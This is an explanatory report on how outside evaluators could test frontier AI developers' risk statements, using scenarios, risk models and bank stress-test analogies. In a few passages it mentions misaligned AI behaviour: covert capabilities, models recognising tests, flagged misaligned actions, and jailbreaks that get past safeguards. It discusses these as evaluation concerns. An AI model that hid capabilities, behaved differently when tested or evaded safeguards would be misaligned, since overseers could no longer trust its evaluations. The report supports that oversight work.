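# Independent scenario testing of advanced AI systems against their declared risks

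## What scenario testing against a declared risk profile is

Scenario testing against a declared risk profile is a way to check what an AI developer has stated about its system's dangers. An outside body writes out step by step how the stated harms could occur, tries those steps on the system, estimates the harm that would result and compares the estimate with the developer's statement. Bank supervisors similarly require banks to show how they would fare in a fixed, severe but plausible scenario, such as a deep recession. Parts of the method are in use for AI, but the full method is still a proposal.

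The method concerns frontier AI systems, which are the most capable AI models of their time together with the software around them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all build them. A useful ability, such as finding faults in software, can also help a criminal break into a network, so developers test their own systems for dangers and publish the results. A safety framework sets out a developer's general policy on severe risks, and a model report assesses the risks of one model. A system's declared risk profile is what these documents state about its risks: which harms it could cause, how likely and how severe they are, under what conditions, and with which safeguards (measures such as refusal training, monitoring or restricted access).

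The company that judges whether a system is too risky to release is also the company that wants to release it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. It adds that a close-knit team can also talk itself out of its doubts in good faith. Publishing more information would only partly help, since some of the relevant detail is rightly confidential and much of it takes an expert to interpret.

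An outsider with access can disagree with the developer on some points even when they agree on the main one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has twice reviewed Anthropic's statements about the risks of AI systems automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both reviews examined the developer's case for its conclusion. A scenario test would add a separate estimate of the harm that an outsider could compare with the developer's.

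### Risk, scenarios and modelled outcomes

"Risk" here has a fairly exact meaning, which comes from the engineering of dangerous plants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, how bad are the consequences? Each set of answers makes a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole collection of triplets:

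R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

A hazard is a source of danger, and how much risk it brings depends on the circumstances. In Kaplan and Garrick's illustration, the ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is far riskier in a rowboat than in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. An AI system's skill at finding software faults is also a hazard. The risk depends on who can use the system, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

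Kaplan and Garrick also objected to the common definition of risk as probability *times* consequence. Under that definition, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is the same risk as one certain death, though few people would treat the two alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence, drawn as a curve that shows the chance of damage exceeding each level.

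They answered the complaint that no list of scenarios is ever complete by adding a category for everything nobody had thought of and giving it a probability too. The problem is worse for AI because a general-purpose system can fail or do damage in so many settings. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and concluded that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on risk. So if a sound estimate from a handful of scenarios already exceeds the risk the developer declared, there is reason to doubt the declaration. A lower estimate doesn't confirm the declaration, because the harm may lie in a scenario that nobody wrote.

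A scenario is a stated sequence of steps from a hazard to a harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ask that a scenario name the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the barriers that may stop them and the final harm. A risk model is a scenario with estimates of likelihood and severity at each step. In one version, which Jackson and colleagues describe, the modeller estimates how often someone starts the sequence, how likely they are to complete it, and how much damage they do if they complete it. The modelled outcome is the harm that the risk model predicts once the evaluator has put the test results into it.

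### Four activities that are easy to confuse

Evaluators measure a capability by setting the system tasks and scoring the results. The tasks may be a bank of questions, or a practice computer network in which the system must find a hidden "flag". In a human uplift study, evaluators instead compare how well people do a task with the AI system and with existing tools such as internet search. The UK AI Security Institute describes all three methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute took its present name in February 2025. The institute warned even then that it could not turn such results into risk assessments without detailed risk modelling. Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, though developers have tended to present it as the output.

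Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws, for instance by looking for "jailbreaks", inputs that get round its safety restrictions. Unlike a fixed benchmark, red teamers can adapt to the system they are testing. But the results vary with the team's make-up, instructions, tools and number of attempts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that many red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the product around it, and raises the concern that the exercise is sometimes done more for show than for protection.

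A compliance audit is a check of whether the developer followed its own procedures and the law. It can catch a skipped test or a missing signature. It cannot show that the procedures were the right ones. (Brundage and colleagues use "auditing" more broadly, to include verifying a developer's safety claims and evaluating its systems.)

Testing a declaration against modelled outcomes uses methods from the other three. For example, the AI Security Institute's red teamers use "scenario-based probing", in which experts test how much a model helps with set steps of a particular crime. Unlike the other three, a scenario test of a declaration has to end in an estimate of harm in the same terms as the declaration, so that the estimate can contradict it.

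A system could pass the first three checks and fail this one, as an invented example shows. A developer called Larkfield declares that its system L-4, with safeguards on, will add no more than $25 million a year to the damage that ransomware does to small firms in one country. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) L-4 solves 30% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark, well under the 50% at which Larkfield's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. A red team finds three jailbreaks in two weeks, and Larkfield closes all of them. Auditors confirm that Larkfield carried out every step its framework prescribes.

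An independent evaluator then runs a scenario in which low-skilled criminals use L-4 to write phishing emails to get into a firm's network. Each request looks like ordinary office work, so the safeguards do not stop it. The emails are somewhat more convincing than those the criminals write unaided, and an attack takes half the time. The evaluator assumes that the criminals spend the saved time on more attacks, and enters the findings into the risk model.

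| Invented figures, per year | Without L-4 | With L-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share that succeed | 2% | 3% |
| Successful attacks | 200 | 600 |
| Average loss per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total damage | $40 million | $120 million |

The modelled outcome is $80 million of added damage, more than three times the figure in the invented declaration. Doubling the number of attempts would by itself have added $40 million. Larkfield's benchmark measured how hard a task L-4 could do, the red team looked for forbidden answers, and the framework had no step for counting attacks. Larkfield could fairly reply that the assumption about saved time is a guess about criminals, which no test of L-4 can settle, and that these figures are averages, where Kaplan and Garrick would want the whole curve. Both objections are about the risk model, and nobody would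 have raised them in response to a benchmark score.

### Who would do what

In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a proposal by Touzet and colleagues for who should do this work. Under the proposal, regulators require developers to build scenario-based risk models of their own systems. The models must allow for dependence between steps, since a system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at the next. Independent experts audit the models. Regulators then compare the outputs, expressed as amounts of harm and their probabilities, with risk tolerance thresholds fixed in advance, and decide whether the developer may deploy the system. The thresholds need to be fixed first because a regulator who chose one after seeing the result could always find one that the system meets.

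Touzet and colleagues call this "one coherent option" and leave both the institutions and the level of tolerable risk to policymakers. They drew on five fields where failure is costly: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. Regulators in such fields often require risk modelling. The submarine case is awkward for a scheme built on probabilities, however, because the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight does not accept probabilistic assessments, which nobody can verify, as grounds for certification. Touzet and colleagues accept part of that lesson and argue that developers should have to prove that the gravest harms cannot happen. They concede that nobody can yet prove this for current AI systems, whose inner workings result from training rather than design.

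A second difficulty is that an auditor who starts with the developer's risk model also starts with the developer's choice of scenarios. In the invented case, Larkfield's model might have covered skilled hackers carefully but left out bulk email. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted developers to supply a baseline model and outsiders to challenge or extend it with their own information. Running scenarios on the system is one way to get that information. The workshop also produced a rule that no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit it.

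As of December 2026, risk declarations exist, but the thresholds in use are mostly verbal, such as "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, with no number attached. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is. Quantitative risk models exist mainly as research, including a set for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

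Outside assessment is largely voluntary. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user and concentrated on capabilities. Full auditing as they define it, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist. Access has improved since. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment that used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Other reviews have been much more limited. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators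 test if an AI model is safe* that questions remain about the field's science and independence.

Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and the Council of Europe's AI convention all leave acceptable risk without a quantitative definition. An outside tester can still compare a modelled outcome with the developer's own declaration, as the procedure below does. However, a developer that honestly declared an enormous risk would pass. Deciding whether anyone should accept that risk would still require a threshold.

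The procedure has six steps:

1. Turn the developer's statement into claims, and write down what result would contradict each one.
2. Choose the scenarios and set out every step from hazard to harm.
3. Appoint an independent evaluator and secure the access that the scenarios require.
4. Run the steps that can safely be tried on the system.
5. Put the results into the risk model and estimate the harm, with its uncertainty.
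6. Compare the modelled outcome with the declaration, and with a regulator's threshold where one exists.

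## Turning a developer's risk statement into claims that can be tested

Developers make statements about risk in several documents, so a tester first has to collect them. These documents include safety frameworks, model reports and, from some developers, a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Many of the statements are too vague for any test result to contradict, so the tester has to rewrite them.

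### What the frameworks promise

Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, and twelve had done so when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) appeared. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer tests whether a model has reached a threshold and promises stronger protections if it has. A framework therefore shows a tester what the developer considers serious, but seldom how much harm the developer expects.

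SaferAI, which also published the proposal by Touzet and colleagues, rated all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, and each of the 780 scores came with quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores.

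Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, while Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the developers' best provisions on every criterion would have scored 51% overall, but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a developer will accept and how it measures that risk. No developer expressed its risk tolerance as a severity combined with a probability. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No developer set a numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

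One criterion scores developers on whether outsiders validate their risk models. Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored 0%, and no developer scored above 50%. Anthropic was one of three that scored 50%, but its score was based on a passage about audits of its security. Anthropic had made no such commitment for the risk models of its main risks.

There are reasons not to rely on the exact percentages. Stelling and colleagues rated what developers had written, so a company that set a threshold far too high could still score well for having one. The criteria come from an earlier framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the rating. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, rated Google DeepMind well above Meta, whereas SaferAI rated Meta one point higher. Anthropic has since replaced the version of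 its framework that SaferAI rated. But anyone can check the finding that matters most to a tester, the lack of numbers, by reading the frameworks.

### What the model reports claim

Model reports are more specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judged that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon" but, "with some uncertainty", that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. On misalignment, where a system acts on aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low".

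Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the new model "meets our Critical threshold" for hacking. According to OpenAI, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

A tester could check that, but it is an admission of danger, so a result that contradicted it would be good news. The decision to release Astra rests on a different claim, that the safeguards keep the danger small enough. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but sets no numerical threshold. Most of the safety claims in the card's summary compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds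 of misaligned behaviour. That is an improvement, but a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves, so the total harm may not fall by half.

Some statements cannot be tested because no result would contradict them. Before the release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. A tester who found such capabilities would have confirmed the statement, and a tester who found none would probably not have ruled them out either. The announcement was still a reasonable warning at the time.

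### Safety cases and the search for contrary evidence

A safety case comes closest to what a tester needs because it breaks the conclusion into claims and gives evidence for each. Stelling and colleagues explain that in an AI safety case, the developer typically argues that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. A tester can refute the first argument by eliciting the ability and the second by getting past the safeguards. The third is harder to test because a model that behaves well in every trial may behave differently elsewhere.

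Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* sets out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Claim 3 is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support Claim 3, and none is stronger than "unlikely". Several weaker arguments can add up to a strong one only if they draw on at least partly separate evidence, so a tester would want to know whether one mistake could undermine all four. The report also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons, but a post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, describes its treatment of both as less formal.

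Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who write a safety case to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will read ambiguous evidence the same way. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is *unsafe*. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They missed the design flaws that the safety case was supposed to catch.

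Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lies in how people write them. In a method called Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask writers to record "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. Writers must investigate each one, then either answer it with evidence or openly accept the doubt that remains. The limitations listed in Anthropic's report are similar to defeaters. One is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A tester could start from that limitation and look for a result that would overturn Claim 1.

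Listing defeaters works against careless optimism, but it works less well against a developer with a product to sell, who can choose defeaters that are easy to answer. Outsiders therefore need to be able to add their own, which requires claims precise enough to have defeaters.

### What a claim has to state

A test result can contradict a claim about risk only if the claim specifies the harm, the actor, the baseline, the conditions of use, the safeguards, the size of the effect and the level of confidence.

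A testable claim should define harm as damage to someone, measured in countable units over a stated period. A claim about Astra's skill at finding security flaws describes a hazard but does not specify the resulting damage. xAI's framework came closer to this standard with a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack.

The actor matters because the same model may help a beginner a great deal and an expert not at all, or the reverse. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Microsoft defines an expert as someone with PhD-level education in a related field. Testers can use both definitions to decide whom to recruit for a trial, though a full description would also include the actor's money and time.

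Developers disagree most about the baseline, meaning what the actor could have done without the system. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares the model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI, and Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" the harm. Suppose three rival models would each triple a novice's chance of success. Each adds a lot compared with the 2021 tools, but almost nothing if the baseline includes the other two models. With that second baseline, all three developers could truthfully declare a negligible effect while the harm still occurred. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards set relative to competitors could all weaken together. A tester should report the result against a fixed baseline, regardless of which baseline the developer prefers.

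The conditions of use include the model's version, the tools connected to it and the people who have access to it. A claim about Fable 5.1 does not carry over to Mythos 5.1, even though the underlying model is the same. A tester should also keep a dated copy of the document whose claims it is testing, because developers can revise it. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates in the month after it appeared, correcting some results and adding appendices on other products.

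A developer also has to state which safeguards it assumes and where they operate. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported, based on the company's August report, that these classifiers did not run on contractor traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. During that period, a claim that assumed the classifiers covered every conversation would have been false, even if they worked well wherever they ran.

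The failure rate of a safeguard also depends on what counts as one attempt. If a safeguard let through one request in ten at random, an attacker who tried ten times would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI allows for this by giving the attacker *n* attempts and counting the safeguard as successful only if it holds every time.

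If a risk statement describes an effect only as "meaningful" or "significant", testers have to guess how large the effect must be to count. "Significant" is especially ambiguous, because in statistics it describes how surprising a result would be if there were no effect, not how large the effect is. In a trial with twenty people, a model could double the success rate without the difference being statistically significant. The developer could then write, accurately in a narrow sense, that the model caused no significant increase. Thresholds can be precise even for an unusual risk. For example, one of the thresholds for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

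A developer's confidence that its model meets a risk tolerance is separate from the probability stated in that tolerance. Stelling and colleagues give, as an example of a well-stated tolerance, a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. A developer might be 60% or 99% sure that its model meets that standard, and the tester should ask how sure it is and on what evidence. Anthropic, for example, relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the results were weak evidence of the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them.

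### Rewriting a vague claim

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" allowed it to offer the model to everyone. A testable version of this claim might be that a person with a biology degree, an ordinary account and a hundred hours will get past the safeguards on a set list of dangerous questions less than 1% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and only Anthropic could supply real ones. This version still covers only the safeguards. Linking it to harm would require a risk model showing what the person could do with the answers.

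A fuller rewriting needs the developer's help. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer whose system L-4 did more damage than declared, is about to release a successor, L-5. Its draft model report contains the sentence "L-5 does not significantly increase the risk of ransomware." The tester sends back questions. Who would the ransomware target, and in what unit is the risk measured? Which criminals does the claim cover, and what access do they have? What is the increase measured against? How well does Larkfield assume the safeguards work? How large would an increase have to be before Larkfield called it significant, and how sure is the company that it will be smaller?

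Larkfield may refuse to answer. It might reasonably object that any figure would be falsely precise, or its lawyers might worry about liability. The tester can first check Larkfield's other documents, since a framework that defines "severe harm" gives some indication of what the company means by "significant". If that fails, the tester can write its own reading of the sentence, send it to Larkfield with a deadline for corrections, and publish it with any reply before testing starts. The tester can also report the result against several readings. The sentence might be false if "significant" means $10 million a year and true if it means $100 million, and readers could then decide which meaning was reasonable.

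If a claim cannot fairly be interpreted in a way that can be tested, the tester should record it as untestable and list it alongside the claims that passed and failed. Otherwise developers would do best to keep their claims vague, since only a developer that quantified its risk could be shown to be wrong.

### The invented claim and its assumptions

In this case Larkfield answers most of the questions. The claim that the tester will take through the rest of the procedure is invented, like the company:

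> In a year of general release with its safeguards on, L-5 will add at most $20 million to the ransomware losses of mid-sized firms in one country, compared with the same year without L-5.

"Mid-sized" means 50 to 249 employees. The actors are criminal groups with basic technical skills and ordinary paid accounts. Larkfield declines to give a level of confidence, so the tester interprets the $20 million as a limit on the average loss over many such years, and notes that this is its own interpretation. Larkfield also provides the assumptions behind the figure.

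| Invented assumption | Value | Where an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks per year, with or without L-5 | 2,000 | Police and insurance records, expert judgement |
| Share that succeed without L-5 | 1% | Past attacks, or a trial in which people work without L-5 |
| Share that succeed with L-5's full help | 4% | A trial with the safeguards switched off |
| Average loss per successful attack | $2 million | Insurance records |
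| Share of attempts in which the safeguards fail | 10% | Attempts to get past the safeguards of the released version |

An "attempt" here is a whole attack on one firm, however many times the criminals rephrase their requests to L-5. Larkfield assumes that the criminals get the model's full help if the safeguards fail and none if they hold. This is a simplification, because a model may refuse to write the malicious program but still improve the email that delivers it.

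Before testing, the tester writes down that a modelled outcome above $20 million a year would contradict the claim. A wrong assumption would not contradict it by itself. For example, if the safeguards turned out to fail in 15% of attempts, Larkfield would have made a mistake worth reporting, but the added losses would still be under the limit as long as its other assumptions held.

Only two of the five numbers, the success rate with full help and the failure rate of the safeguards, depend on L-5 in a way that trials of the system can measure directly. The number of attempts depends on what criminals choose to do, and Larkfield has assumed that they will attack no more often once L-5 is available. In the earlier invented case, however, extra attacks alone pushed L-4's damage past the declared limit.

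## Choosing and writing the scenarios

In its assumptions, Larkfield treats a ransomware attack as one event that either succeeds or fails. The tester cannot attack a real firm, but it can safely try parts of an attack on a practice network. It therefore has to divide the route from hazard to harm into steps and decide which ones to test.

So far, few people have done this thoroughly for AI. Touzet and colleagues found that published scenarios tend to cover a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out part of the chain of events that leads to harm. Published estimates also depend too much on what was easy to measure, when the scenario should determine what is measured. Engineers in older industries start from the scenario, and three of their methods can be adapted to AI: event trees, fault trees and STPA.

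### Forwards from a capability, backwards from a harm

An event tree starts with one event and traces what could happen next. At each barrier, the analyst draws one branch where the barrier holds and another where it fails, until every branch ends in harm or safety. The tree below follows one attack on a mid-sized firm without L-5. The figures are invented, and together they give the 1% success rate that Larkfield assumed.

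- Criminals attack a firm.
  - They fail to get into its network (90%). No loss.
  - They get in (10%).
    - The firm stops them before they reach its important systems (75%). No loss.
    - They reach its important systems (25%).
      - The firm restores its data from backups (60%). No loss.
      - The firm cannot restore its data (40%). Average loss: $2 million.

The probability of the last outcome is the product of the percentages for the steps leading to it: 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.01. Each percentage applies only to attacks that have reached that step. Criminals who get in are probably more skilled than those who don't, so the tester should not take the 25% from a study of criminals in general.

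Suppose that with L-5's full help criminals get in 20% of the time and reach the important systems in 50% of those cases, while backups still fail 40% of the time. The success rate becomes 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 4%, which is Larkfield's other figure. The tester can now check separately whether L-5 helps criminals get in and whether it helps them reach the important systems.

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from the harm and works backwards through its possible causes. If the harm needs several causes together, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities, adjusting for any dependence between them. If any one cause is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate. For two independent causes with probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

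Working backwards can reveal routes that the developer left out. Larkfield assumed that criminals get L-5's help only when its safeguards fail, which happens in 10% of attempts. But criminals might also get that help through another company's product built on L-5. If this second route worked in 5% of attempts, independently of the first, criminals would get help in 14.5% of attempts. As with L-4, they might also get useful help by making requests that look ordinary.

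The tester can also work backwards from the declared limit, as bank supervisors do in reverse stress testing, where they fix a loss and ask what could plausibly cause it. Larkfield's figures imply losses of $40 million a year without L-5, and its claim fails if losses with L-5 exceed $60 million. When 10% of attempts get the model's full help, the average success rate is 1.3%. At that rate, about 2,300 attempts a year would cause $60 million in losses. That is only about 15% more than the 2,000 Larkfield assumed, so the tester needs a scenario about how many attempts criminals have time to make.

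### Unsafe interactions between people and the system

Trees work best when harm comes from a barrier that fails. Harm can also occur when every part works as its designers intended. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who criticised safety cases, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such accidents. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, then maps who or what controls each part of the system and what information they receive. For each control action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller omitted it, took it when it shouldn't have, took it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or too late. Finally, the analyst works out why any of these might happen.

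Suppose Larkfield's monitoring software flags suspicious accounts and an employee reviews each flag within two working days. The company chose that limit when an attack took a week. If L-5 cuts the length of an attack to one day, the software can flag the account correctly and the employee can meet the deadline, but the account may be suspended only after the damage is done. A test of the software's accuracy would miss this problem. The tester would have to time the steps of the attack and compare the total with Larkfield's response time.

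STPA does not produce probabilities, and it can produce a very long list of possible problems. Analysts who need numbers usually use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines event and fault trees with estimates of likelihood and damage. This method became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why standard probabilistic risk assessment does not fit AI. An engineer can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like that. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. The paper compares assessing such a system to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself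 during operation".

In their version, the assessor goes through the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. For each, the assessor traces paths forward to possible harms and back from harms to possible causes. The assessor then places estimates of likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and records the evidence and assumptions behind them. These estimates also draw on results from benchmarks and red teaming.

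Broad bands avoid false precision when there is little data, and they are good enough for deciding which scenarios deserve attention. But they can't settle a claim like Larkfield's. The company's assumptions imply $12 million of added losses against a limit of $20 million, and both figures could easily fall in the same band.

### Finding the bottleneck

Even a small tree has more steps than a tester can study well. Testers use bottleneck analysis to find the steps that currently hold attackers back and assess whether the AI system could make those steps easier.

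In a chain of steps, if one step now succeeds with probability *p*, perfect help with that step can multiply the overall success rate by at most 1/*p*. In the invented tree, perfect help could raise the overall rate tenfold if it were for getting in, fourfold for reaching important systems, and two and a half times for defeating backups. If criminals already managed some step 95% of the time, a model that performed it flawlessly would raise the overall rate by only about 5%. A tester could therefore learn little about harm from a developer's reported score on that step, whether the score was alarming or reassuring.

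The step with the most room for improvement isn't always the one to test, because L-5 might be no use for it or police records might already give a good answer. Bottlenecks also move as steps get easier. Once attackers can get in easily, the firm's internal defences limit them, so the tester should try some steps together as well as separately. Some bottlenecks lie outside the chain. For example, a criminal group has only so many working hours, and if each attack took less time, there is no fixed limit on how many more it could make.

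For L-5 the tester chooses three things to measure: how often people get in, how often they then reach the important systems, and how many hours each attempt takes. It will use insurance records for the backups, since it has no reason to think that L-5 affects them. The invented scenario might read as follows:

> Three people with basic technical skills and ordinary paid accounts have 40 hours to attack a practice network built to resemble that of a 100-employee firm with typical defences. Similar teams attempt the same task without L-5. The tester records each stage reached and the hours spent.

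The file should also include the reasons for each detail. If the practice network had no defences, L-5 would look more dangerous than it is, and Larkfield could rightly object.

### How bank stress tests work

Financial regulators have more than fifteen years' experience of choosing scenarios for powerful companies, though their early record was poor. US rules mentioned stress testing in the 1990s, but banks ran the tests themselves. *Stress Testing the Banking Agencies* (Turk, 2020) reports that supervisors did not check how rigorous the tests were and accepted almost anything a bank called a stress test.

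That changed in early 2009, when investors could not tell which banks would survive the financial crisis. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave 19 large institutions the same two scenarios, a baseline and a deeper recession with a further severe fall in house prices. The banks projected their losses over two years, and more than a hundred supervisors and economists checked and adjusted the figures. In May the Federal Reserve published the results for each bank. Ten of the 19 needed more capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses), $75 billion in total. Barr (2025) recounts in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that nine of the ten raised it privately within six months. Michael Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, worked at the Treasury at the time.

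The test was credible partly because the government had the means to deal with bad results. Judge notes in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that Congress had already provided $700 billion, which the Treasury could use to rescue a bank that failed the test and could not raise money elsewhere. Without such means, regulators hesitate to run a public test that might start a panic. An AI regulator might be similarly hesitant to test a system that millions of people already depend on.

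Congress made the tests annual in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. By Turk's count, four firms fell short of the quantitative requirements in 2012, one in 2013, one in 2014 and none from 2015 to 2018. The Federal Reserve could also reject a bank's plans for poor risk management. It rejected Citigroup's in 2014 because it did not trust the bank's methods for projecting losses, though it had identified no weakness in the bank's finances. It gave up this power in 2020 and instead tied each large bank's capital requirement to its test result.

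The calculation begins with a few economic figures. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Federal Reserve's models use such figures to estimate a loss rate for each type of loan, then apply those rates to each bank's loans. The models also project the bank's income. From the losses and income, the Federal Reserve calculates how the recession would change the bank's capital ratio, which is its highest-quality capital as a share of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

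The requirement, known as the stress capital buffer, then follows from a formula described in the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025):

buffer = (starting ratio − lowest projected ratio) + four quarters of planned dividends

Everyone knows before a bank stress test how a bad result will affect the capital the bank must hold. The bank's buffer is the fall in its capital ratio plus its planned dividends, both measured as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, with a minimum of 2.5%. Suppose a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the scenario and it plans dividends worth 0.5%. Its buffer is 3.5%, so if it has $400 billion of risk-weighted assets, it must hold $14 billion of capital on top of the ordinary minimum.

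### Who writes the scenarios, how severe and how many

A developer knows its system best and can see how customers use it, but it also has an interest in choosing scenarios that the system will handle well. The same problem arises in banking even when banks supply only one input to a model. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) objected to a revised model that would rely on banks' own estimates of some income and expenses, because it would encourage them to make more optimistic estimates.

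An independent evaluator who has tested several developers' systems may notice what one developer has overlooked, and can quickly write a new scenario after a surprising result. But a developer can ignore an evaluator's scenario if it dislikes it. A regulator can require developers to use a scenario, and can give them all the same one, though it may lack expertise and will probably be slow. These strengths are easy to combine. Developers could submit scenarios, as the EU's Code of Practice already expects of them, evaluators could add others, and a regulator could set a common core. Developers should be able to object to any scenario but not veto it.

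Common scenarios let people compare developers and make it harder for a company to complain that the tester singled it out, but everyone may prepare for the same few dangers. Barr warns of a "model monoculture", in which banks neglect their own risk management and crowd into assets that look safe in the official models. Common scenarios also miss dangers specific to one system, so some scenarios should be written for each developer.

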